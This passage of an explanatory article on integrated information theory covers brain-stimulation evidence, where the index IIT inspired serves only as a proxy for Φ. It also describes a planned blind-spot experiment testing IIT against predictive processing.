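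Evidence from brain stimulation has a similar limit. When researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, the electrical response is more varied and widespread in people who are awake than in people who are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. IIT inspired the index that measures this, and doctors use it to assess patients with brain injuries. But Barrett and colleagues stress that the index is a proxy for Φ, not an approximation of it, because Φ isn't well defined for a real brain. They also note that the results fit weaker versions of IIT, in which integrated information need not be identical to consciousness, and arguably fit rival theories too. Researchers can calculate Φ for animats, but they have no reports of experience to compare it with, as they do for people.

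A further test compares IIT with predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, 't Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment on whether people's experience of space is distorted around the part of the visual field where each eye has no receptors. Tononi, Boly and Friston are all co-authors. The experiment bears on IIT's claim that the feeling of space comes from grid-like connections between neurons, which is more distinctive of the theory than its claim about the general location of consciousness.
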